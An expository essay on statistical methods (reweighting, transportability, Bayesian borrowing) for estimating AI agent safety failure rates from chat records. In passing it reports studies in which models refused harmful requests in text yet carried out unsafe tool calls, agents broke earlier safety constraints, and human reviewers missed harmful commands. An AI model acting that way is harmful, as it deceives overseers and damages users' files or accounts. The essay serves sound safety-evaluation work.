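# Transportability, reweighting and Bayesian borrowing: carrying safety evidence from chat assistants to AI agents

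## The problem: from a chat failure rate to an agent failure rate

Importance weighting, causal transportability and Bayesian borrowing are statistical methods for drawing conclusions about one population from evidence about another. In the standard example, from medicine, too few children have a rare disease for a large trial, so statisticians look for ways to use adult trials in the estimate for children. Wang, Mercier and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another*, found 218 distinct methods for doing so in 159 papers. In their terms, the *source* is the population the evidence comes from, and the *target* is the population the conclusion is about.

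AI developers have a similar problem. A developer that runs a chat assistant collects a very large record of conversations. It also offers the model as an *agent*, which acts through tools (running code, sending mail, changing files) as well as replying in text, often over many steps. The record of agent use is much smaller. Suppose the developer wants to know how often the agent goes along with a request that it should have declined or stopped to check. We call this a *failure*. Failures are rare, so a small record contains few or none, and the developer can learn little about the failure rate from a few hundred uneventful agent runs. The chat record has a million cases, so the developer would like to treat chat as the source and agent use as the target.

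The general question is external validity, which *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) defines as whether the support for a claim extends to the populations, circumstances and workflows of actual use.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, makes a similar argument, though from older models to a newer one rather than from chat to agents. People had used Anthropic's earlier models so widely, sometimes with high stakes, that the company thought any consistent pursuit of bad goals would probably have produced warning signs, and it had seen none. Because Opus 4.6 resembled its predecessor in training and capability, Anthropic judged such goals very unlikely in the new model too. The report calls this "not a fully general form of argument" because it requires a previous model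 that is similar in training and not dramatically less capable, as well as good visibility into how people used that model.

Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview was further ahead of its predecessor than earlier releases had been of theirs, so Anthropic gave the argument from similarity less weight in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). It also noted that people were using the new model more autonomously, and more as an agent, than any earlier model. By August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

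The argument has two premises, a record and a claim of similarity. Extra data strengthens only the record.

### Case mix and conditional failure rate

Let $X$ stand for the features of a case that the developer writes down, such as its topic, and let $Y$ be 1 if the case ends in failure and 0 if it does not. Write $P$ for probabilities in chat and $P^*$ for probabilities in agent use. The agent failure rate is then

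$$P^*(Y=1)=\sum_x P^*(x)\,P^*(Y=1\mid x).$$

The first factor, $P^*(x)$, is the share of agent tasks that are of kind $x$ (the case mix). The second, $P^*(Y=1\mid x)$, is the failure rate among tasks of that kind. The chat rate has the same form without the stars, and it can be a poor estimate of the agent rate if either factor differs between chat and agents.

Under *covariate shift*, the mix of cases differs between source and target, but each kind of case fails at the same rate in both. Under *conditional shift*, the failure rate for the same kind of case differs. Machine-learning writers often call conditional shift "concept shift", as in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021). The two shifts usually occur together.

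According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), covariate shift is the natural assumption where $x$ causes $y$. This partly fits chat and agent use, because a request comes before the model's response and shapes it, but the request is not the only cause. If the presence of tools also shapes the response and $X$ does not record it, the failure rate for the same $x$ will differ between chat and agent use, which violates the covariate shift assumption.

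Whether a difference counts as a conditional shift or a change of mix therefore depends on what the developer chose to record. For example, the developer might record in $X$ only that a case is "about money". Most such chats might be questions about budgeting, while most such agent tasks are instructions to pay somebody. The failure rates for "money" then differ, which is a conditional shift. If the developer splits the category into questions and instructions, some or all of that difference may become a change of mix.

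The two diagnoses call for different remedies. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) examines a model that predicted employment from census data. It was right 70% of the time in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% of the time in Maryland. Maryland might have more of the kinds of people whose employment the model already predicted poorly in West Virginia, in which case reweighting the West Virginia data could help. Or people with the same demographics might have different chances of having a job in the two states, in which case researchers would need to collect new data in Maryland or find additional features that make the relationship stable across states.

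Cai and colleagues also point out that one can compare failure rates only for kinds of case that both populations contain. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) describes the shift in $Y$ given $X$ as ill-defined where the populations do not share the same cases. An agent task with no counterpart in chat has no chat failure rate to borrow. Statisticians use the term *overlap* for the requirement that every kind of target case also occurs in the source.

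### A worked example

Take a fictitious developer with a record of one million chat requests, which fall into three kinds. All the numbers are invented.

| Kind of case | Share of chat | Chat requests | Failures per 100,000 in chat | Expected chat failures | Share of agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and questions | 70% | 700,000 | 1 | 7 | 10% |
| Programming | 29% | 290,000 | 5 | 14.5 | 60% |
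| Money, accounts or personal records | 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 30% |
| All | 100% | 1,000,000 | 3.15 | 31.5 | 100% |

The chat average is 0.70 × 1 + 0.29 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 3.15 failures per 100,000 requests. Requests involving money, accounts or personal records are 1% of the total but produce nearly a third of the failures.

If all three failure rates stay the same and only the mix of cases changes, the agent average becomes 0.10 × 1 + 0.60 × 5 + 0.30 × 100 = 33.1 per 100,000, more than ten times the chat figure. The average rises because people ask the model to do riskier things, even though it behaves as before on each kind of case.

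Next suppose that access to tools also triples the failure rate for money, accounts and personal records, from 100 to 300 per 100,000. The agent's average failure rate rises to 93.1 per 100,000. The developer could not have predicted this second increase from the chat record.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives the standard formula for dividing such a change in two. In the notation above, the difference between the agent rate and the chat rate is

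$$\sum_x \big[P^*(x)-P(x)\big]P(Y=1\mid x)\;+\;\sum_x P^*(x)\big[P^*(Y=1\mid x)-P(Y=1\mid x)\big].$$

In the first sum, the mix changes while the failure rates stay at their chat values. In the second, the failure rates change while the mix stays at its agent values. Here the sums are 29.95 and 60, which add up to the full difference of 89.95.

How the increase divides between the change in mix and the change in rate depends on which is applied first. Tripling the failure rate on money requests first, while keeping the chat mix, raises the average by only 2 per 100,000, because so few chats concern money. The remaining 87.95 is then attributed to the change in mix. The total is the same in either order. A tester who gave the model tools but drew requests in chat proportions would see the average rise only from 3.15 to 5.15 per 100,000, and could easily conclude that the change was minor.

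### What sample size gives, and for whom

Suppose the chat record were spotless. If the true failure rate is $r$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-r)^n$. The largest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record solves

$$(1-r)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

With 95% confidence, the failure rate is at most about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3.

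In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to use the rule, crediting a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley. They reviewed published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the absence of such events was still compatible with a risk of 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

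If the fictitious developer saw no failures in a million chats, the upper bound on its chat failure rate would be 0.3 per 100,000. No failures in 300 agent tasks would bound the agent rate at one in a hundred. To show from agent tasks alone that the agent rate is no worse than 3.15 per 100,000, the developer would need about 95,000 tasks in a row without a failure, which is the practical reason for wanting to use the chat record.

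However, the bound holds only for the population the trials came from. Even within chat, it varies widely by type of request. Only 10,000 of a million failure-free requests concern money, accounts or personal records, so the bound for those is 3 in 10,000, or 30 per 100,000, which is a hundred times looser than the bound for the full million. Drug-safety specialists already apply the rule separately to age and sex groups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. The trials also have to be independent. A million requests from a smaller number of users, many near-copies of one another, count as fewer than a million independent trials.

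Ten times as much chat data would tighten each of these bounds on the chat failure rate tenfold, but it would place no bound on the agent failure rate. To bound the agent rate, the developer needs an assumption that relates it to the chat rate. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about observational studies in general: even an estimate based on many millions of records is credible only if a stated assumption connects those records to the question.

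### Three families of methods

The methods differ mainly in the assumption they use to link the two settings. Importance weighting reweights the chat records so that their mix of cases matches that of agent tasks. It assumes overlap between the settings and the same failure rate for each kind of case in both. Causal transportability uses a causal diagram, marked with the mechanisms that may differ between the settings, to determine whether the target rate can still be calculated from the available data. It assumes that the diagram is right. Hierarchical Bayesian borrowing treats the two failure rates as related but unequal and uses the chat data, at reduced weight, to help estimate the agent rate. It assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that nothing known before seeing the data indicates which setting has the higher rate.

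Of the 218 methods that Wang and colleagues counted in the medical literature, 184 were Bayesian and nine were classed as causal inference. This count is weak guidance for AI developers because the review left out any paper that had no primary outcomes from the target population. Its methods therefore come from settings where investigators already had some target data to check the source against. A developer with no agent record would have no such data.

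### Reasons to expect transfer and reasons to doubt it

The best reason to expect chat evidence to carry over is that the chat assistant and the agent can be the same model, whereas adults and children have different bodies. When they are the same model, both use the same weights, the numbers that training produces. Those weights contain whatever training taught the model about declining requests, whether or not tools are present.

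There is also some evidence that models behave stably across settings. Anthropic reported that its past models had not changed their behaviour in major, safety-relevant ways between internal testing, broad internal use, ordinary public use and high-stakes public use. Its internal use includes a great deal of agentic coding. The company based this judgement on monitoring and user reports, which would probably reveal a dramatic change but would be unlikely to reveal a rise from 100 to 300 failures per 100,000.

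A model with the same weights can also behave differently as an agent because it gets different input. Tools add file contents, web pages and error messages to its context. In a long run, the situation at each step depends on what the model did earlier, so the model partly determines its own case mix. In preliminary results from *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents on long tasks, some unsafe outcomes emerged only after several safe steps. A developer who classified those runs by their opening request would have classed them as harmless.

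The consequences change as well. A person can ignore a chat assistant's bad advice about a bank transfer, but an agent can make the transfer itself. Human review could catch some of these errors, but developers are giving agents more permission to decide without human input, according to a 2026 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. The review that remains can be cursory. Anthropic found that most of its staff who used its coding agent let the agent's code changes and simple commands through automatically. When people did review commands, their checks appeared weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task.

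Direct comparisons of chat and tool use give further grounds for doubt. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) concluded that a model's refusals in text are not a reliable proxy for the safety of its actions. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on matched requests with and without tools, and found that 10% to 52% of the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. These results are evidence that $P^*(Y=1\mid x)$ can differ widely from $P(Y=1\mid x)$, so a developer who assumes the two are equal needs to justify that assumption. The percentages do not estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use, because researchers wrote the requests for a test.

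## Whether the two records count the same event

The formulas above use $Y$ for failure in both settings and "case" for whatever could fail. A case in a chat record is usually one request and one reply, but in an agent record it may be a whole task with hundreds of tool calls. Reweighting, transport and borrowing all require that the two rates measure the same outcome per comparable unit.

Published comparisons often break this rule. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a paper that reported 89% success for its own method of making a model misbehave and 31% for a rival method. For the 89% figure, a harmful prompt in effect counted as a success if any of 392 sampled replies was harmful, while the 31% figure was based on one reply per prompt. If a single reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply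 in 392 is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. A chat rate per reply and an agent rate per task can differ in the same way.

### Turns, steps and tasks

Developers cannot always group an agent's *steps* (its individual tool calls) into tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on nearly a million tool calls from customers who build their own products on its models. The company had no reliable way to join those calls into sessions, so it analysed each call separately, which gives more weight to tasks with many calls. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in its own coding agent, Claude Code, but that is a single product that people use overwhelmingly for software.

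Steps also differ in how much exposure to risk they carry. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that took 98 actions, only two of which changed anything outside the agent. It renamed its own account after a colleague and sent a message to the wrong person. For a claim about harm, those two changes may be a better measure of exposure than the 98 actions.

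A grader who scores each reply only against the request just before it will also miss failures that appear only across the whole task. For example, in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents on harmless tasks broke safety constraints they had received many turns earlier, at a rate of 11.5% for GPT-5.5. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends reporting violations per step, the share of tasks with any violation and, where feasible, the number of steps before the first violation.

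### From a rate per step to a rate per task

In the worked example, programming requests fail 5 times per 100,000 in chat. Assume for the moment that each agent step fails at the same rate, that one failed step makes the task a failure, and that a programming task takes 200 steps. If the steps fail independently, the chance that a task contains at least one failure is

$$1-(1-0.00005)^{200}\approx 0.00995,$$

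or about 1%. Now suppose that the steps fail all together, so that in 5 tasks out of 100,000 every step fails and in the rest none does. Each step still fails at a rate of 5 per 100,000, but only 0.005% of tasks fail. The same step rate is compatible with task rates that differ 200-fold.

The cases in between follow from a simple identity. Let $N$ be the number of failed steps in a task. Its average is 200 × 0.00005 = 0.01, however the failures cluster, and

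$$P(N\ge 1)=\frac{E[N]}{E[N\mid N\ge 1]}.$$

The task failure rate is therefore 0.01 divided by the average number of failed steps in tasks with at least one. If that average is ten, 0.1% of tasks fail. The average cannot be below one, so the task failure rate cannot exceed 1%. A cautious developer can use this ceiling without knowing how failures at different steps depend on each other, provided the step failure rate is right for agent steps. The ceiling rises with the length of the task and reaches 10% at 2,000 steps.

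Failures can cluster even if no step influences the next. Suppose one task in 1,000 is dangerous, with a 5% chance of failure at each step, and all other tasks are safe. The average step rate is again 5 per 100,000. Nearly every dangerous task fails, so the task rate is about 0.1%, a tenth of what it would be if all steps were independent and equally likely to fail. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect when they sampled 49 replies to each of 100 harmful prompts. In most settings about 20% of single replies were harmful. But the share of prompts with at least one harmful reply rose as the sampling became more random, because more prompts had a small chance of producing harm rather than almost none.

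A record of single chat requests cannot show how an agent's failures would cluster over 200 steps. Long conversations resemble an agent's run more closely, but a person writes between replies and may correct a mistake before it spreads.

Tests of agents suggest considerable clustering. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) tested agents on the same 180 adversarial scenarios with limits of four and ten turns. The share of unsafe runs was 43.3% with four turns and 49.4% with ten. If every turn carried the same independent risk, the four-turn result would imply about 76% after ten turns, although runs that ended early may explain some of the gap. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found a similar pattern in ordinary software tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. When a model attempted a task several times, the attempts all succeeded or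 all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts had been independent given the task's length.

Errors also carry over from step to step. Wang, Wen and colleagues used an AI model to trace 95 failed agent runs and found that the original mistake typically occurred 18% of the way through, long before its effect became visible. These runs failed at their tasks but were not necessarily harmful, so they illustrate how dependence between steps arises but don't provide a figure to use for safety failures.

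If each task ran only once, an agent record may not show whether the risk of failure stays constant or falls during a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that agents face a constant risk of failure per unit of task length, so that doubling the length squares the chance of success. In 2026 Ord concluded instead that the risk falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the usual curve of success against task length cannot establish this, because a mix of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve as a risk that falls within every task. Repeated runs of the same task can separate these explanations, but only under further assumptions, such as that the runs are independent once the task is fixed.

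Estimating the success rate of a whole run from the success rate of single steps works best when the steps are designed to be separate. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the correct move is always known, so the researchers could test a random sample of steps, supply the correct input to each and estimate the success rate of the whole run. But when an agent sorts somebody's mail, its earlier mistakes carry over into later steps, and often nobody knows the correct next step.

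A task can succeed even if one of its steps fails, although the calculation assumed otherwise. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found errors in 17.4% of the segments in failed runs and 6.3% of those in successful runs. Whether an agent can recover depends on the outcome, since it can repeat a malformed search but cannot take back a password it has sent to a stranger.

### Words, attempts and completed actions

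A model complies with a harmful request by writing text in chat and by calling a tool as an agent. A single turn can contain both a refusal and the refused action. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found a genuine written refusal alongside 33.6% of the harmful tool calls that its open-weight models made. A grader would score those turns as safe after reading only the text, but as failures after reading only the calls. Gupta and colleagues measured a different problem, in which the model refused in chat and acted in a separate trial with tools.

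A tool call also shows only that a model attempted an action, not that the action succeeded. Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades its models ordered went through, and it believed that many apparent thefts of data were tests. *BLINDSPOT* grades what the tools did and has an "indeterminate" category for runs cut short by a broken tool or an interruption. If 5 runs in 100 are unsafe and 20 are indeterminate, the failure rate is 5% of all runs or 6.25% of the runs with a clear result. The section on matched requests describes an experiment that separates attempted from completed violations.

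Chat has a similar ambiguity. A model without tools may reply that it cannot delete the files but explain how to do it. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts such replies as non-refusals because they cite a lack of tools rather than the harm. A developer who counted every "I can't" as a refusal would get a lower chat failure rate from the same conversations.

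That study also had to use different graders. A program could find harmful tool calls by searching the agent's output for particular functions, but judging the chat replies took another language model. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for the effect of grading errors. If the true failure rate is $a$, the grader catches a share $s$ of real failures and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless cases, then the expected recorded rate is

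$$s\,a+f\,(1-a).$$

Suppose the true failure rate is 5 per 100,000 in both settings and both graders catch 90% of failures. If the chat grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 and the agent grader never makes that mistake, the chat record will show about 104.5 failures per 100,000 and the agent record 4.5. The measured rate for chat is about 23 times as high only because the graders differ. Human review of the flagged cases can remove false alarms but cannot recover failures the grader missed. The developer also needs to check the graders separately in each setting, since overall accuracy can hide different kinds of mistake.

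### Reynolds's audit of the joins

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) argues that two inferences can each be well supported while an argument that combines them is not. In its invented legal example, a model answers 90% of questions correctly when it receives the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from a product that searches for its own sources. Both findings could be true and a fifth of the reviewed drafts still be defective, if the product overlooks a controlling case in that fifth and the lawyers check only the citations they see.

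Reynolds proposes an audit that compares five fields wherever an argument infers one finding from another: object, population, conditions, outcome and period. If a field differs, the argument needs separate evidence to bridge the difference. The audit gives the following results for the argument "low harm rate in chat, therefore low harm rate as an agent".

| Field | Chat record | Claim about agents | Possible bridge |
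|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The model with its chat instructions | The model plus the software that runs its tools and manages its context | Tests of the same model in both forms |
| Population | Requests that people type into chat | Tasks that people hand over | A shared classification of requests, with overlap |
| Conditions | No tools; a person reads the reply | Tools, files and web pages; perhaps nobody watching | Matched requests with and without tools |
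| Outcome | A harmful reply | A harmful action somewhere in a task | One definition, with graders checked in both settings |
| Period | Past use of one version | Future use, perhaps of a later version | Later data and new tests after updates |

All five fields differ. The difference in the object field is easy to overlook because the developer may use the same model in both settings. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) varied the set-up of coding agents on four scientific tasks and found that the information given to an agent affected its score more than model size did. This is evidence about capability, but it is a reason to describe the whole system rather than only name the model.

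Matching all five fields is still not enough. Suppose one study shows that models with fewer chat failures also make fewer harmful tool calls, and another shows that human reviewers stop 90% of harmful calls. Write $B$ for a model's chat failure rate, $D$ for whether its agent attempts a harmful call and $Z$ for whether harm follows after review. Reynolds's formula for such a chain is

$$P(Z\mid B)=\sum_d P(Z\mid D=d,B)\,P(D=d\mid B).$$

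Combining the two studies can give the wrong answer even when they agree on every field, because the review study supplies only $P(Z\mid D)$, an average over all the models. The model that behaves best in chat might make few harmful calls, but those few might look like routine work. If reviewers stop only half of them, five times as many get through as we would expect from the average.

One might object that this adds nothing to *argument-based validity*, an approach from educational testing that the psychometrician Michael Kane developed. On Kane's account, validation means supporting a proposed interpretation and use of a test's scores, including every assumption they rely on, rather than the test itself. An argument that meets this standard would already have to defend the step from chat evidence to claims about agents.

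Reynolds accepts that Kane's framework has room for these assumptions, but he replies that Kane's weakest-link rule presupposes that there is a chain. In AI, different organisations often produce the studies separately and somebody joins them later, so whether the conclusions connect is a separate question. This seems a fair defence of the audit as a working procedure, but not a claim to a new theory of validity. Reynolds has not tested whether evaluators who use the audit catch more errors, and he warns that they could rescue a failed claim by narrowing it until it passes. The audit also does not measure how much a mismatch matters. For causal claims, Reynolds defers to more formal tools such as selection diagrams, which mark the mechanisms that may differ between settings.

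The audit also distinguishes evidence that extends the chat result from evidence that replaces it. A developer who measures the agent failure rate directly on a large sample of agent tasks can report that rate without relying on the chat record. The measurement does not show that chat behaviour predicts agent behaviour, because one model supplies only one pair of overall rates. To test that relationship, the developer needs failure rates in both settings for several models or several kinds of request.

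### A command that the user runs

Suppose a user asks a chat assistant how to free some disk space. The assistant suggests a command that would also delete the user's backups, and the user runs it. An agent given the same request runs the same command itself. The command and the damage are the same in both cases, but the difference in who ran the command may mean that the two records don't contain the same event.

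Whether the chat and agent records count the same event depends on the outcome the developer has chosen. Suppose the model produces a destructive command 5 times per 100,000 requests in both settings, and chat users run one in five of these commands. If the outcome is "the model produced a destructive command", the rates are equal. If it is "the user lost files", the rate is 1 per 100,000 in chat and 5 per 100,000 for an agent that acts without asking. The rate of lost files in chat usually cannot be calculated from the chat record, which does not show what the user did after reading the reply.

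It is therefore better to link the records by counting commands produced, and to treat execution as a separate step that needs its own evidence, which agent logs can often provide. An agent that asks before every command is close to the chat case, since a person still decides whether to run it. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but Anthropic found that new users switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions and very experienced users in more than 40%. In Anthropic's broader sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have some human involvement and 0.8% appeared irreversible.

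Equal production rates are also an assumption. An agent can list a folder's contents before deleting it, which might prevent the mistake, or it can misread the list and delete more. Some chat users relay this information by hand, pasting each command's output into the conversation and asking what to run next. Their conversations are probably the part of the chat record most like agent tasks. A developer could grade each conversation as one task and learn something about how failures cluster over successive steps, although a person still chooses whether to run each command.

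## Reweighting chat records to match the mix of agent tasks

A developer can give more weight to the chat records that most resemble agent tasks. Importance weighting multiplies each chat record's outcome by how common its kind of case is among agent tasks, divided by how common it is in chat, then averages the results. The method needs outcomes from chat but only task features from agent use, so the developer doesn't have to find or grade any agent failures. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the same procedure as a way to estimate a deployed model's performance when nobody has labelled its recent cases. The calculations below assume that the chat and agent records count the same event per comparable unit.

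### Why the weighted average works

Let the weight of a case of kind $x$ be $w(x)=P^*(x)/P(x)$. The average of $w(X)Y$ over chat is

$$E_P[w(X)Y]=\sum_x P(x)\,\frac{P^*(x)}{P(x)}\,P(Y=1\mid x)=\sum_x P^*(x)\,P(Y=1\mid x).$$

The chat share $P(x)$ cancels, which leaves the chat failure rates averaged over the agent mix. Under covariate shift, $P(Y=1\mid x)$ equals $P^*(Y=1\mid x)$, so this average is the agent failure rate. The cancellation requires overlap, because the weight is undefined for a case that never occurs in chat.

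With $n$ chat records, the estimate is the average of $w(X_i)Y_i$. Each term has an expected value equal to the agent failure rate, so their average does too. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that its errors would average to zero over many repeated samples. This holds for any sample size and any pattern of failures across kinds of case, provided that the weights are correct and both assumptions hold.

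Importance sampling, a technique from computer simulation, uses the same identity. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) applied it to covariate shift, to fit a prediction model rather than estimate an average. A model too simple to be right everywhere should be most accurate where people will use it, so Shimodaira weighted each training case's contribution to the fit. *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026) recounts that the best weight in large samples is the ratio $P^*(x)/P(x)$.

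In the worked example, the weights and weighted failures are as follows.

| Kind of case | Weight | Expected chat failures | Weighted failures | Share of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and questions | 0.10 / 0.70 = 0.143 | 7 | 1 | 0.3% |
| Programming | 0.60 / 0.29 = 2.07 | 14.5 | 30 | 9.1% |
| Money, accounts or personal records | 0.30 / 0.01 = 30 | 10 | 300 | 90.6% |
| All | | 31.5 | 331 | 100% |

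Dividing 331 weighted failures by a million records gives 33.1 per 100,000, compared with 3.15 before weighting. About 91% of the estimate comes from roughly ten observed failures on money requests. Each of them adds 3 per 100,000, nearly as much as the whole unweighted chat rate. If the developer saw exactly ten, a 95% confidence interval for the expected number would be 4.8 to 18.4, so the money requests could contribute from 14 to 55 per 100,000.

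### Effective sample size

The usual measure of what weighting costs is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, give a short derivation. Suppose that $n$ independent outcomes all have the same variance $\sigma^2$. Their weighted average has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{\sum_i w_iY_i}{\sum_i w_i}\right)=\sigma^2\,\frac{\sum_i w_i^2}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2},$$

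while a plain average of $m$ outcomes has variance $\sigma^2/m$. The two are equal when

$$m=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Correct weights average 1 over the chat record, so the numerator of the effective sample size formula is about $n^2$. The average squared weight is 0.10²/0.70 + 0.60²/0.29 + 0.30²/0.01, or about 10.26. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000,000 / 10.26, or about 97,500, which is roughly a tenth of the chat record.

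Even that figure is too optimistic here, because its derivation assumes that every outcome has the same variance. The variance of a rare failure is close to its rate, so a money request has about 100 times the variance of a writing request. Money requests also have the largest weights. Survey statisticians often measure the precision lost to weighting with Kish's design effect, which relies on a similar assumption. According to the 2023 paper on the software package *balance*, it assumes no correlation between the weights and the outcome.

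Elvira and colleagues start from a stricter definition, which compares the actual variance of the weighted estimate with the variance of an average taken directly from the target. By that definition, the million chats are equivalent to about 36,500 agent tasks. They also propose a version of the formula that takes the outcome into account. Here that means applying the formula only to the records that ended in failure, which gives about 12 effective failures. The standard error is then about 9.5 per 100,000, which is $1/\sqrt{12}$, or 29%, of the estimate.

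A large effective sample size can also hide a shortage of failures, even when all the weights are equal. Elvira and colleagues show that the usual formula then gives the full sample size no matter how rare the event is, while the error relative to the true rate grows without limit as the event becomes rarer. Developers should therefore report the effective number of failures alongside the effective number of records.

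If the chat record were spotless, the weighted estimate would be zero, which would say nothing about its uncertainty. The rule of three still gives a bound. The worst case compatible with the record puts all the risk in the kind of case with the largest weight, so the upper bound on the agent rate is

$$\frac{3}{n}\,\max_x w(x).$$

With a million chats and a largest weight of 30, the bound is 9 per 100,000. That is 30 times looser than the bound for chat, but more than 100 times tighter than the one-in-a-hundred bound from 300 agent tasks without a failure. This improvement depends on the covariate shift assumption being true.

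A developer can make the assumption more plausible by recording more about each case, but this usually makes the weights more extreme. Suppose that questions about money make up 0.95% of chats and 3% of agent tasks, while instructions to move money make up 0.05% of chats and 27% of agent tasks. The weight for instructions is then 540, and the effective sample size by the usual formula falls from 97,500 to about 6,800. Only 500 chats now represent more than a quarter of agent tasks. If those chats failed at a rate of 100 per 100,000, the expected number of failures among them would be 0.5.

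### Estimating weights from text

With three kinds of case, the developer can count the records of each kind in both settings and divide one share by the other. Even 300 agent tasks would be enough to estimate a 30% share of tasks concerning money to within about 3 percentage points, a small error compared with the uncertainty from ten failures. But $X$ is often the whole text of a request, and few requests occur twice, so the developer has to estimate how common similar texts are in each setting. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* warns against estimating the two distributions separately and dividing, since each is hard to estimate.

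One alternative is to train a classifier to tell agent requests from chat requests. Let $\hat\pi(x)$ be the probability it assigns to the request having come from the agent record. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives the conversion to a weight, which follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\hat w(x)=\frac{n_{\text{chat}}}{n_{\text{agent}}}\cdot\frac{\hat\pi(x)}{1-\hat\pi(x)}.$$

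The first factor corrects for the sizes of the two training sets, and the second is the classifier's odds. Suppose the developer trains on 10,000 chats and 1,000 agent tasks, and about 100 of the chats and 300 of the agent tasks concern money. A good classifier then gives a request about money a 0.75 probability of being an agent task. The odds are 3, and multiplying by 10, the ratio of chats to agent tasks, gives the correct weight of 30. The same paper uses *cross-fitting*, in which each record gets its weight from a classifier trained on other records. Otherwise, a classifier that had memorised a chat record could give it a misleadingly low weight.

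A classifier that separates source from target too well produces useless weights. If the text includes a list of tools or a file path, the classifier can recognise the setting and ignore the request. It can also find accidental differences when each text has many numerical features and the sample is small. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports this failure for three of four safety classifiers, under every kind of shift tested. The researchers represented each text by an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that encodes its content, and a simple classifier separated source from target perfectly. Every source record then received the minimum weight the procedure allowed, 0.1.

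If every chat record gets the same weight, the normalised weighted average equals the original average, and the effective sample size is as large as it can be. In the worked example, a developer whose weights came out equal would get 3.15 failures per 100,000 and an effective sample size of a million, which could look like proof that chat and agent tasks were alike. Reducing the embeddings to 32 numbers helped the researchers diagnose the problem, but it did not show which of the discarded information mattered for safety.

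The developer can also fit the ratio directly, without a classifier. The aim is a function $f$ that is as close as possible to $w$ on average over chat. Expanding the squared error gives

$$E_P\big[(f(X)-w(X))^2\big]=E_P[f(X)^2]-2E_{P^*}[f(X)]+\text{constant},$$

because the weighting identity turns the chat average of $w(X)f(X)$ into the agent average of $f(X)$. The unknown ratio now appears only in the constant, so the developer can minimise the rest using samples from both settings.

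*Fisher Random Walk* (2025) used a variant of this method to compare language models on medical questions. It reduced the question embeddings to fewer dimensions, then reweighted questions on clinical knowledge to resemble questions on college medicine. The reweighted comparisons closely matched those from the real college medicine questions, and the unweighted ones did not. The two topics were already moderately similar. Clinical knowledge and medical genetics had more distinct distributions, and chat and agent requests may differ more than either pair.

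*Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (Adil and Błasiok, 2025) gave the first end-to-end guarantees for the classifier approach with logistic regression, a standard classifier. Under its conditions on the two distributions, the number of samples sufficient for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^8$. For an error of 10 per 100,000, that factor alone is $10^{32}$. This is a worst-case guarantee, so real data may need far fewer samples, but it has no practical use for failures this rare.

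### Clipping and very large weights

A common response to extreme weights is to *clip* them, replacing any weight above a limit with the limit itself. In the worked example, clipping at 10 raises the effective sample size from 97,500 to about 284,000 but lowers the estimate from 33.1 to 13.1 per 100,000. The clipped estimate looks more precise but is much further from the truth. Clipping makes an agent look safer than it is whenever the kinds of case with the largest weights are also the most dangerous, as they are here.

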